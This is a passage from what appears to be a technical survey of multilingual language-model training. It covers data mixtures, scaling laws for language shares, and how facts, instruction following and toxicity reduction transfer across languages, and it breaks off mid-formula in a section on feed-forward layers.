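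Still, English did surprisingly well for a language that isn't closely related to any of the 13 and shares a script with only three of them. The quality of English web text may be part of the reason. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual data curation, compared bilingual models trained on the same unfiltered text in the other language, but with either ordinary or carefully selected English text. The selected English text improved scores in 12 of 13 other languages, all except Bengali. The tests were multilingual versions of MMLU and a science exam, plus a reading test, so the gain may come from knowledge and reasoning learned in English rather than from better command of the other language. This would also explain why English can improve test scores without reducing the loss much.

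*Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* reports that unequal data quality between the languages, as well as unequal quantity, is a major reason bilingual models do worse than monolingual ones. Filtering the data for quality, using only good English text as the guide, reduced the gap to 1 percent for French, German and Chinese.

### The order in which languages appear

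Another idea is to introduce languages in stages so that they compete less. Foroutan and colleagues compared four schedules using 3-billion-parameter models. The first used all the languages from the start. The second used only English for the first quarter of training and then all the languages. The third began with English, added Arabic, Chinese and Russian after a quarter of training, and added the rest at the halfway point. The fourth started with those four languages and added the rest after a quarter of training.

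The schedules made little difference to the other languages, whose average loss ended up nearly the same under each one. Whenever a schedule added new languages, the loss in the earlier ones jumped and then recovered. English benefited from appearing first, but only because those schedules contained more English. The three-stage schedule had the most English text and the lowest English loss.

### From 25 languages to 400

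The same team then kept the amount of English constant and changed the number of other languages. Each 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English. The other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 most common non-English languages in a large web corpus, either in natural proportions or with temperature sampling at τ = 3.3.

| Other languages | English loss, natural shares | English loss, temperature sampling | Tokens for the top 25, natural shares | Tokens for the top 25, temperature sampling |
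|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 60.1 billion | 60.1 billion |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 55.8 billion | 40.2 billion |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 55.1 billion | 30.5 billion |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 55.0 billion | 25.3 billion |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 55.0 billion | 22.1 billion |

Foroutan and colleagues found that, under natural shares, English loss was the same with 400 other languages as with 25, and the average loss in the more common other languages was also stable. They therefore don't attribute the curse of multilinguality to the number of languages.

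But under natural shares, the extra languages add very little text. In the 400-language model, the 300 least common languages have about 100 million tokens between them, or 0.1% of the training data. The 25 most common still have 55 billion of their original 60 billion tokens. The model can cover 400 languages this way without having to learn much about most of them, so it isn't surprising that adding them doesn't hurt performance in the others. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so each new language in their runs added substantially to what the model had to learn.

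Temperature sampling is closer to that situation. It gives the same 300 languages about 16.6 billion tokens, and here the loss does rise, by as much as 0.1 for the more common non-English languages. Much of this increase comes from missing data, since the top 25 languages lost almost two thirds of their text. The increase was smaller when the team held the earlier languages' data constant at each step and added the new languages' text on top.

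English is a cleaner case, because it had 40 billion tokens in every run. Its loss still rose at every step, by 0.032 in total, or about 3 percent more perplexity. The effect is small but looks real. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rise to weaker transfer from German and French, which help English but get less text under temperature sampling. Low-quality text and competition for the model's parameters could have the same effect, and this experiment can't separate the three.

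These results are compatible with a measurable curse of multilinguality. A rise of 0.03 in a model with 3 billion parameters is consistent with the 0.08 that Dag and colleagues measured in smaller ordinary models. The curse seems mild at this size and seems to depend on how much text is added in the new languages.

Foroutan and colleagues found some direct evidence that other languages help English. They trained models on 1,834 languages, with no English, and varied the share of text in the 1,789 least common ones from 6 to 33 percent. The more text the 45 more common languages had, the lower the loss on English. The researchers attribute this to related languages such as German and French, and report that English performance correlated most strongly with the shares of Slavic, Germanic and Romance languages. But the shares of all the common languages rose and fell together, so the correlations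 don't establish which of them helped. Slavic languages had the highest correlation, which would be odd if closeness to English were the main cause.

### Does it help to have one dominant language?

Developers often try to even out the shares of different languages, assuming that balance helps transfer. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this assumption with artificial languages in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024). They gave every English word two unrelated codes and wrote each piece of training text in one set of codes or the other. This created two languages with identical grammar and meaning but no words in common. A model that can't transfer what it learns between these two languages is unlikely to do so between English and French.

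Their main measure was token efficiency. They took the number of tokens that a single-language model would need to do equally well in a language, and divided it by the number that the bilingual model had in that language. A value above 1 means that the other language helped, and a value below 1 means that it hurt. The models had 85 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens:

| Mixture | Perplexity, first language | Perplexity, second language | Token efficiency, second language |
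|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of English, 50/50 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| Two copies of English, 90/10 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 2.08 |
| English and French, 50/50 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 0.88 |
| English and French, 90/10 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 1.27 |

When a model was trained on equal shares of two copies of English, the copies interfered with each other, and two separate models, each trained on half the data, would have done better. With a 90/10 split, each token in the rarer copy helped as much as two tokens would have in a separate model.

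Measurements inside the model support the same conclusion. The team compared the lists of numbers that the model used for the same word in the two copies. Their similarity averaged 0.02 with equal shares and 0.28 with the 90/10 split, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing in the same direction. The adjustments that training made for equivalent sentences were also more alike with the 90/10 split, at 0.53 compared with 0.07 for equal shares. It seems that a dominant language gives the model a structure that the rarer language can reuse, whereas the model tends to develop separate structures for two equal languages.

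The result was even clearer with ten copies of English. With equal shares, each copy had 120 million tokens and a perplexity of about 35.5. When one copy made up half of the data, the other nine had only 67 million tokens each, yet their perplexity improved to 33.4.

More transfer doesn't usually mean a better result for the rarer language. In the two-copy experiment, the second copy still did worse with 10 percent of the data (32.8) than with 50 percent (26.1). The 90/10 split was better than the even split for both copies only with four times as much training or a model of about 300 million parameters.

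The case for imbalance is weaker with real languages. French gained from a dominant English, as the table shows, but those figures depend on the two languages sharing some vocabulary entries. With separate vocabularies, the token efficiency of French was only 1.05. Imbalance also didn't make the model's internal representations of English and French more alike. The benefit disappeared with longer training, as the token efficiency of the rarer language fell below 1. A larger model increased the benefit. Schäfer and colleagues call the evidence for real languages inconclusive.

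They also tried a schedule that starts at 90/10 and switches to 10/90 halfway, so the shares are equal overall but not at any one time. This beat a constant 50/50 split in both languages when the two were copies of English and there was enough data, but it did worse in both when they were English and French. Together with the four schedules that Foroutan and colleagues tried, this suggests that changing the order of real languages in training gains little.

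### Predicting a good mixture

Testing every possible mixture at full scale would cost far too much, so researchers fit formulas to results from small models and use them to choose the shares for a large one. This is hard because each language's loss could depend on the share of every other language. Two formulas treat this possible dependence in opposite ways.

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, assume that transfer between language families is small enough to ignore. They sorted 23 languages into five groups, trained more than 100 models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, and fitted this law:

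*L_i* = (*E_i* + *A_i*/*N*^α_i + *B_i*/*D*^β_i) · *p_i*^(−γ_i)

*L_i* is the loss for group *i*, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the total number of training tokens and *p_i* the group's share of them. The part in brackets is the Chinchilla law and gives the loss for a model that trains on this group alone. The last factor raises the loss as the group's share shrinks, and the formula includes no other group's share.

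The exponent γ_i measures how sensitive a language group's loss is to the group's share. It ranges from 0.068 for Germanic languages, where halving the share raises the loss by about 5 percent, to 0.131 for the Indic group, where halving it raises the loss by about 10 percent. The exponents hardly changed with model size or the amount of data, so small models can be used to estimate them for large ones.

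To test the assumption, He and colleagues kept the share of Romance languages at 20 or 50 percent and varied the split between Germanic and Slavic. The Romance loss hardly changed, and three other combinations gave the same result. As a check, they divided the Indic languages between two groups. A larger share for one group then lowered the loss of the other, so the test could detect transfer where it existed. However, not all the groups are true families, since half of the "Indic" languages, including Tamil and Telugu, belong to the unrelated Dravidian family.

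The law implies that the best share for each language group is roughly proportional to its γ_i, if a developer measures each group's loss relative to a model trained on that group alone and counts all groups equally. That gives the Indic group about 30 percent and the Germanic group, which includes English, about 13 percent. Compared with equal shares, this mixture lowered the total relative loss by only 0.3 percent in a model with 85 million parameters and 0.7 percent in one with 1.2 billion.

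He et al. acknowledge that the law fails when a language family's share of the training data is very small. At a share of zero, it predicts an infinite loss, but a real model would still benefit somewhat from training on other families.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, drop the assumption and give every language some credit for its effect on every other. Their law has the same form, but it replaces the share *p_i* with a weighted sum for each target language *j*:

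Θ_j = Σ_i *p_i* · φ_ij

The weight φ_ij measures how much language *i* helps language *j*, on a scale where the most helpful language, normally *j* itself, gets 1. Suppose Japanese had a weight of 0.5 for Chinese, and Spanish had a weight of 0.3. A mixture of 5 percent Chinese, 55 percent Japanese and 40 percent Spanish would give Chinese a total of 0.445. If Japanese and Spanish swapped shares, the total would fall to 0.415. The family law would use 0.05 in both cases.

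The weights come from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. For every possible set of the other languages, it measures how much the loss in *j* falls when *i* is added, then averages the results. The exact calculation for seven languages requires 127 trained models. Cao and colleagues therefore also use an approximation that needs only one training run. At each step, it checks whether the adjustment that would lower the loss in *i* would also lower the loss in *j*. In a test with seven languages, the approximate and exact weights had a correlation of 0.94.

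The most direct comparison of the two laws used Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, which belong to three different families. Cao and colleagues held Chinese at 5 percent and varied the shares of the other two. The family law predicts no change in the Chinese loss, but the loss changed, and the law explained none of the variation (an *R*² of zero or less). ShapleyLaw reached an *R*² of 0.931. Japanese helps Chinese much more than Spanish does, probably because Japanese and Chinese share many characters and words.

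He and colleagues' measurements could still be correct, because their data had no Japanese or any other language with such close ties to a different group, and they never took the group under test below 20 percent. Text in other languages matters most when a language has little text of its own, as the Russian pivot runs also suggest. But a low share can't be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues found a clear difference between Japanese and Spanish even when Chinese made up half of the mixture.

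They then used each method to choose a mixture of ten languages and trained a model with 243 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of it:

| Method | English share | Average loss over the ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 26.0% | 2.411 |
| Equal shares | 10.0% | 2.444 |
| Temperature sampling, τ = 2 | 13.2% | 2.468 |
| Family law | 14.1% | 2.475 |
| ATLAS | 1.5% | 2.535 |
| Common Crawl proportions | 61.4% | 2.549 |
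| FineWeb-2 proportions | 80.6% | 2.713 |

ShapleyLaw gave the best mixture, and equal shares came second, ahead of every other formula. The family law was at a disadvantage because six of the eight families in the test contained only one language. The two mixtures that copy the proportions of web corpora, with English at 61 and 81 percent, did much worse than equal shares, and the one with 81 percent had the highest loss. This agrees with the first set of runs by Foroutan and colleagues, which also used 100 billion tokens in total and in which the other languages got worse once English passed about 40 percent.

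ShapleyLaw has had less testing on languages with very little text. When Cao and colleagues checked it on random mixtures, they excluded any that gave a language 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, because training became unstable. All the Swahili runs in the first table would have fallen below that cutoff. Other methods also account for interactions between languages, such as the one in *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2025).

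The best mixture also depends on what the developer wants to improve. When Cao and colleagues optimised for the average score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in English, French, Spanish, German and Croatian, their law gave a mixture of 95.7 percent English and 4 percent Croatian, with almost nothing for the other three. The resulting model averaged 35.6 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for equal shares. This average can rise mainly because of English, so a developer who relies on it could end up with a nearly monolingual model.

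## Why facts learned in one language are often missing in another

Most of the studies so far judged a language mixture by its loss. A model can have a low loss in Arabic and still fail to answer an Arabic question about a fact that appeared only in its English training data. Predicting text depends mostly on grammar, vocabulary and common phrases, which a model can learn from almost any Arabic text, but a particular fact may appear in only a handful of documents, all in one language. Researchers use the term compartmentalisation when a model stores a fact in a way that lets it recall the fact only in the language it was learned in.

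Qi, Fernández and Bisazza documented such inconsistencies in 2023 and proposed a measure called RankC, which compares how a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages. But consistent answers don't prove that knowledge carried over from one language to the other, because the training data may have contained the fact in both.

### The ECLeKTic benchmark

To get around this problem, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, looked for Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. They assumed that a topic with an article only in German, such as the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt's films, rarely comes up in training text in the other 11. They made 384 questions from these articles, translated them into the other languages and had people check them. The model has to answer from memory, without a search engine.

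The benchmark's overall success score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the original language and the language of the test. Its transfer score is the same share, counted only among questions the model answered correctly in the original language. In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success, at 41.6 percent, and a transfer score of 65 percent. It therefore failed in the other language on about a third of the questions it had answered correctly in the original.

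Misunderstanding the questions explains little of this. Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall success rate was 34.5 percent with the question alone, 47.4 percent when also given the title of the original article, and 94.3 percent when it could read the article.

Scores have risen since. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports 16.4 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 46.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues tested 20 models in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (2026), where the open model GPT-OSS-120B answered 25.4 percent of the translated questions correctly. That figure is slightly high by comparison because it includes correct answers to questions that the model got wrong in the original language.

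Facts learned in other languages can also be missing in English. *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual* (Kang and Kim, 2025) tested four models on exam questions that called for factual knowledge, written in Chinese, Korean or Arabic, and then on the same questions in English translation. All four models did better in the original language on the Chinese and Korean questions, and two did on the Arabic questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for example, scored 78.1 percent on the Korean questions in Korean and 67.6 percent in English. Machine translation may have garbled some questions, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can recall in English whatever they learn in other languages.

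### Counting how often a model reads a fact

ECLeKTic relies on a guess about what the models read. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this by inventing 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". They had a language model restate each fact in 200 to 300 short texts per language, in styles such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They then mixed these texts into the pretraining data of models they trained from scratch on two languages.

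The team divided the facts into 16 groups of 128. The model saw each group 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in one language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in the other, so that every combination occurred once. After training, it answered five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language. Gaber and colleagues then fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

acc_A = α + β_A·*N_A* + β_B·*N_B* + ε

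Here acc_A is the accuracy on a fact's questions in language A, *N_A* and *N_B* are the numbers of times the model saw the fact in each language, and ε is the error. The coefficient β_A is the accuracy gained from one exposure in language A itself (a native exposure), and β_B is the gain from one exposure in the other language (a foreign exposure). The score is their ratio:

score = 100·β_B / β_A

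The score is the accuracy gained from seeing a fact once in another language, as a percentage of the accuracy gained from seeing it once in the language being tested. If those gains are 0.001 and 0.020, the score is 5 percent. At 100 percent, it wouldn't matter in which language the model read the fact. The published figures average the scores for both directions between two languages.

A model with 360 million parameters, trained on equal amounts of English and Arabic, scored 0.9 percent. A model trained on English and Russian scored 1.9 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on English and Arabic scored 5.9 percent. For the small English–Arabic model, the fitted line implies that 1,000 occurrences of a fact in the English training text raise accuracy in English by about 49 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 points for 1,000 occurrences in Arabic.

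Although almost none of the facts in the Arabic text became available in English, training on it did make the same model better at predicting English. The model's perplexity on English text was 19.53, compared with 20.51 for a model trained on the English half alone.

Two common remedies made no clear difference. One replaced random words in the training text with their translations, and the best of nine settings scored 2.2 percent. The other added a training objective that pulls together the model's internal representations of matching Arabic and English passages. Its best score was 2.5 percent, which is well within the measurement noise.

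### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in grammar, script and subject matter, and any of these could keep facts from carrying over between them. To isolate the effect of having different tokens, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English, each with its own set of token codes. Schäfer and colleagues used the same construction to study language imbalance.

The score was −2.6 percent for the small model and −1.5 percent for the large one, both within noise of zero. Even when the two copies contained the same documents, apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1 percent. Separate token sets are therefore enough to stop facts from carrying over, even without any linguistic difference.

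The model had learned nearly the same structure twice. Its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, formed similar patterns in the two copies, and a single mathematical transformation could line up much of one pattern with the other. But the embeddings of matching words pointed in unrelated directions, so what the model learned about a word in one copy did not carry over to the other.

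Gaber and colleagues then forced part of each embedding to be identical in both copies:

| Share of the embedding tied together | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | −2.6% |
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 82.7% |
| 90% | 95.8% |

Between 20 and 50 percent, the model starts to treat the copies as largely the same language. The team also gave matching words identical embeddings at the start of training, then let them change. This scored 78.6 percent, so the model made good use of the match, but training also eroded it.

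Sharing a few whole tokens also worked if they were common. When the copies shared only the most frequent 2 percent of the vocabulary, which made up half of the running text, the score was 59.9 percent.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, used the same construction with up to eight copies of English and measured loss instead of facts. In one comparison, a model with eight copies took five times as many training steps as an ordinary model to reach the same loss. They also included passages that appear first in one copy and then in another, like a text followed by its translation. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but with two copies this didn't reduce the loss on ordinary text. With eight copies, it did reduce the loss for a model of about 1 billion parameters once these pairs made up half of the data. So a model's ability to translate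 between two languages is poor evidence that what it learns in one carries over to the other.

### Writing Arabic with English tokens

If separate tokens also stop facts from carrying over between real languages, giving Arabic the same tokens as English should help. Gaber and colleagues did this by replacing every Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary of 11 million entries, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. One sentence comes out as "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". Where several Arabic words have the same English translation, the dictionary adds a number to tell them apart, so a program can turn the text back into Arabic before users see it.

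The score rose from 0.9 to 12.6 percent for Arabic and from 1.9 to 23.3 percent for Russian. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 5.9 to 12.5 percent for Arabic. English perplexity also improved.

The team also had to check that shared meaning, and not merely shared symbols, made the difference. They shuffled the dictionary so that Arabic words became unrelated English ones, and did the equivalent with the two copies of English:

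| Languages | Separate tokens | Shared tokens, same meaning | Shared tokens, shuffled meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% | 23.3% | 3.6% |
| Two copies of English | −2.6% | 100% (by definition) | −2.6% |

Arabic written in Latin letters, but not translated, scored −0.3 percent. A shared alphabet does little by itself when the words are unrelated.

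Even with shared meanings, Arabic stays far below the 100 percent that two identical languages reach. This may be partly because the dictionary is crude and partly because the languages really differ. Tying only half of each embedding gave 82.7 percent with two copies of English, but 1.7 percent with the translated Arabic. So tokens are one barrier among several, and this experiment doesn't establish how much of the problem they cause in real languages.

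The translated Arabic takes about 30 percent more tokens than ordinary Arabic, which makes the model more expensive to run. Gaber and colleagues tested the method only with pairs of languages, and it's not clear how many languages could share one set of English tokens before they began to interfere with each other.

### Different scripts in reasoning models

The results on token sets may explain a pattern in much larger models. In *ECLeKTic*, Gemini 2.0 Pro had high transfer scores among languages written in the Latin alphabet, including Indonesian, which is unrelated to the others, but its score from Portuguese to Japanese was 23.5 percent.

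*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) looked for the same pattern in five open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It used ECLeKTic and a similar benchmark, MultiLoKo. After allowing for how well each model reads the language of the question, it found that a model was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the question was in the same script as the original source. A shared language family made no significant further difference, and asking in the original language didn't help beyond the effect of the shared script.

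Names seem to be part of the reason why a question's script matters, even though these models do almost all of their thinking in English whatever the language of the question. A Spanish name usually looks the same in an Indonesian question, but in a Japanese one the model has to work out the original from a phonetic spelling. When Bandarkar and colleagues put the original name at the start of the model's thinking, accuracy on ECLeKTic rose by 2.1 points for questions in a different script and 0.5 points for the rest. They also fine-tuned two models on a few hundred examples of careful reasoning about what a name might have been before translation. This raised the score of one of them, Qwen3-30B, from 18.1 to 18.9 percent.

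Both gains are small next to a gap of 12 points, so names can't be the whole explanation. But the pattern fits what Gaber and colleagues found in their experiments, where facts transferred between languages only through tokens that had the same meaning in both. Languages in the same script share such tokens, in the form of names and borrowed words.

### How firm the invented-fact results are

The scores from Gaber and colleagues have wide margins of error. The small English–Arabic model scored 0.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval from −5.5 to 7.4. The improvement from the dictionary was 11.7 points, with an interval from 7.5 to 16.1, so it is clearly larger than the noise. However, the team trained each model only once, so these intervals don't include variation between training runs.

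The straight-line formula is also a rough fit, because accuracy rises quickly over the first few hundred exposures and then levels off. Gaber and colleagues tried a curved formula as well:

acc_A = *a*·log(*N_A* + α·*N_B* + 1) + *b*

In this version, α is the number of native exposures that one foreign exposure is worth, and the score is 100·α. It fits the data better but gives very different numbers:

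| Model | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic, 360 million parameters | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| The same, with the dictionary | 12.6% | 0.49% |
| English–Arabic, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 0.09% |
| The same, with the dictionary | 12.5% | 0.28% |
| Two copies of English, identical at the start | 78.6% | 45.1% |

By the curved formula, 1,000 exposures to a fact in dictionary-mapped Arabic are worth about five in English. Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the three numbers in the curved formula can compensate for one another, which makes α hard to pin down. That's reasonable, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on which formula is used. Under both formulas, facts hardly cross between ordinary English and Arabic. A larger model appears to help under only one of them, where the score rises from 0.9 to 5.9 percent, while under the other it falls from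 0.15 to 0.09 percent.

Every model in the study trained on equal amounts of two languages, but commercial models train on unequal amounts. Schäfer and colleagues found that models shared more between copies of English when one copy dominated the training data. An Arabic share of 5 or 10 percent, which Gaber and colleagues didn't test, might therefore give a higher score than 50 percent, or a lower one if the model learns too little Arabic to connect it with the other language.

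### Removing facts from Persian

A second experiment used real facts and a more common way of building a bilingual model. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in to keep it from forgetting. They chose 500 facts, such as the city where Albert Einstein died, and removed evidence for them from the Persian text. If the model could still pick the right answer in Persian, it had probably learned the fact in English.

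The model chose among five answers, and the wrong ones were deliberately close to the right one. For an Iranian poet's birthplace, for instance, they would be other Iranian cities. The table gives its accuracy in Persian, first on all the facts and then separately for those it got right and wrong in English:

| Persian training text | All facts | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
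| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

Training on the full Persian text raised the English-only model's accuracy by about 21 points. Removing every mention of the subjects from that text cut the gain to about 6 points. Removing unrelated text did not reduce the gain, so the drop comes from the missing facts rather than from having less Persian text.

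Some knowledge did carry over. With the subjects removed, the model was right in Persian on 39.9 percent of the facts it knew in English and on 24.4 percent of those it didn't. The model without any Persian training showed almost no gap. RankC, the measure from Qi and colleagues, also rose from 4.4 to 14.6 out of a possible 100.

Accuracy in Persian depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in the English text. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions, accuracy was close to that of a model that knew no Persian. For those with between 1 million and 10 million, it was 51 percent, compared with 82 percent for the model trained on the complete Persian text. Facts about Iranian and other Persian-related subjects hardly carried over. These subjects had a median of 284 mentions in the English data, compared with 196,000 for globally known subjects. The facts that carry over from a mostly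 English training mixture are therefore mainly about subjects that English speakers write about.

This helps to reconcile the experiment with the near-zero scores from Gaber and colleagues, who showed their models each fact at most 1,000 times per language. If a foreign exposure is worth 0.15 percent of a native one, as their curved formula suggests for Arabic, then 196,000 mentions would count as nearly 300 native ones, which is enough to learn a fact. This estimate stretches the formula far beyond the range they tested, and most mentions of Einstein don't include where he died. But it suggests how famous facts could reach every language while obscure ones don't carry over.

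The test is harsh in that a model that has never seen Einstein's name in Persian must recognise it from its spelling alone. Oji and colleagues tried to correct for this by putting the names back in neutral sentences that revealed none of the facts, but accuracy fell further, to 28 percent. They suggest that the repetitive sentences taught the model a shallow, Persian-only idea of each name.

### Do larger models close the gap?

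Li, Huang and colleagues proposed a training method called PreAlign in 2024. According to Gaber and colleagues, they found that knowledge gaps between languages narrow as models grow. They concluded that larger models learn to align languages without special help. The rising ECLeKTic scores seem to support this conclusion.

But a larger model is also more accurate in every language, including the one in which the fact appeared in its training data. In the earlier example, a native exposure added 0.020 to accuracy and a foreign one added 0.001. If both gains doubled in a larger model, they would be 0.040 and 0.002. Someone asking in Arabic about a fact from the English training data would get more correct answers from the larger model, but the score would still be 5 percent. Gaber and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Li and colleagues to this adjustment.

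Goldman and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Qwen 2.5 models. Overall success on ECLeKTic kept improving up to the largest size, about 72 billion parameters, but the transfer score rose by only about 7 points between the 14-billion-parameter model and the largest. Most of the improvement in overall success came from answering more questions correctly in the original language.

Even the transfer score can mislead. A model that got every question right half of the time in every language would have no gap, but it would repeat its correct answers in a second language only half of the time, for a transfer score of 50 percent. A model that was more certain of its facts would score higher without sharing them any better between languages.

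Bajpai and colleagues tried to correct for this. They asked each question ten times in each language and fitted a line relating the success rate in other languages to the rate in the source language. The slope is their Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. A slope of 1 means the model does equally well in the source language and the others.

Whether larger models seem to transfer knowledge between languages better than smaller ones can depend on the measure used. GPT-OSS-120B answered 25.4 percent of the translated ECLeKTic questions, compared with 18.0 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, and its transfer score was also higher, at 61 percent compared with 53.5 percent. The HAT score was about 0.82 for both, so the larger model had learned more facts but transferred about the same proportion of them. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multilingual exam, the gap in accuracy between English and other languages grew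 from 2.7 percentage points in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 6.4 in the largest, which suggests worse transfer, but the HAT score rose from 0.58 to 0.77. The smallest model had a narrow gap because its accuracy in English was so low that there was little room for it to fall in other languages.

By this measure, larger models in the Gemma 3 family transfer somewhat better, but the gains are much slower than raw accuracy suggests. Reasoning carries over between languages much better than facts do, and newer models have nearly closed the gap in reasoning. When Bajpai and colleagues split the models by training-data date at January 2025, the median HAT score rose from the older group to the newer, from 0.91 to 0.98 on school mathematics, from 0.73 to 0.88 on MMLU-ProX-Lite and from 0.65 to 0.75 on ECLeKTic. Sharing a script made almost no difference in mathematics, but on ECLeKTic the average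 was 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between those that don't.

HAT scores of 0.6 to 0.8 are compatible with the scores of 1 to 6 percent from Gaber and colleagues because the two measure different things. The HAT score compares final accuracy in finished models, which may have read a fact many times and in more than one language. Gaber and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of a single exposure in one language carries over to another, in small models straight after pretraining. Accuracy matters more to users, while carry-over matters more for training efficiency, because a model that has to learn each fact separately in each language needs more data and more capacity to store the facts.

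Researchers also disagree about whether the facts are really missing. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that models often have the right answer in the other language but give it less reliably. Asked in Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly dates the sports organisation Kreeda Bharti to 1992. Asked in Hebrew, it often gives a wrong year, but its answers scatter around 1992 rather than across all of history. Combining repeated answers shouldn't help if the model has no access to the fact, but combining ten answers narrowed the gap between languages, and methods of this kind raised transfer scores by up to 12 points. The paper estimates that for about 90 percent of the ECLeKTic questions, the model has the answer but gives it less reliably.

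That estimate is probably too generous, because it compares averages of many answers. If the wrong answers balance out, the question counts as a match, even though someone who asks once may well get a wrong answer. Still, the results are good evidence that large models carry a weak trace of many facts into other languages, which a low score on a single attempt would hide. This is consistent with the invented-fact experiments, where exposure in another language may also have left a trace too faint to change the model's choice among four answers.

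## How behaviour taught in one language carries over to others

A model fine-tuned on English examples of good replies usually gives better replies in other languages too, even though facts from its English training data are often missing there. This is probably because answering an Arabic question about an obscure actor requires a stored fact that the model can recall from Arabic words, while replying more helpfully or less rudely mostly requires using abilities from pretraining differently. If several languages already share the processing behind those abilities, fine-tuning in English changes it for all of them.

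### Instruction following

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of requests. *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (Chirkova, 2024) tuned models on English data alone and tested them on requests in other languages. The models could reply in the right language with full, helpful answers, but only if the English dataset was large enough and the training settings were chosen with other languages in mind. Even then, their factual accuracy was low and they sometimes made language errors.

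Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, measured how much instruction following carries over. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Cohere's multilingual model Aya 23 on 10,000 English examples. GPT-4o then rated the models' replies to 200 requests in each of eight languages on a scale from 1 to 5. A reply in the wrong language automatically scored 1.

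| Model, tuned on English only | English | French | Arabic | Average of the seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23, 35 billion parameters | 4.58 | 4.48 | 4.20 | 4.22 |
| Aya 23, 7 billion | 4.19 | 3.99 | 3.31 | 3.56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 4.05 | 3.13 | 1.44 | 2.30 |

Llama did almost as well as the smaller Aya model in English but far worse in other languages, probably because its pretraining included less text in them. Its Arabic score is so low that it must often have replied in the wrong language or given answers that were barely useful.

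Adding 400 fine-tuning examples in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese raised the smaller Aya model's average score outside English from 3.56 to 3.84, and further examples added little. Its Korean score rose from 3.44 to 3.73 without any Korean examples. However, the languages left out of fine-tuning stayed about as far behind the included ones as before.

### Reducing toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested whether English preference training could make models less toxic in other languages. Their training data consisted of 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic continuation and a preferred, non-toxic one. They then gave the models about 1,000 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages, and generated 25 short continuations of each. An automatic classifier scored the results. The table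 shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages:

| Model | Before | After | Parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% | All |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% | All |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% | Under 2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% | Under 2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% | Under 2% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% | Under 2% |

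The models also became somewhat less fluent. For mGPT, the perplexity of the continuations, as measured by another model, rose from 18.7 to 23.7.

Li and colleagues traced the effect in mGPT to its feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of the network. Leaving out some details, such a layer computes

MLP(*x*) = Σ_j σ(*k_j* · *x*) · *v_j*

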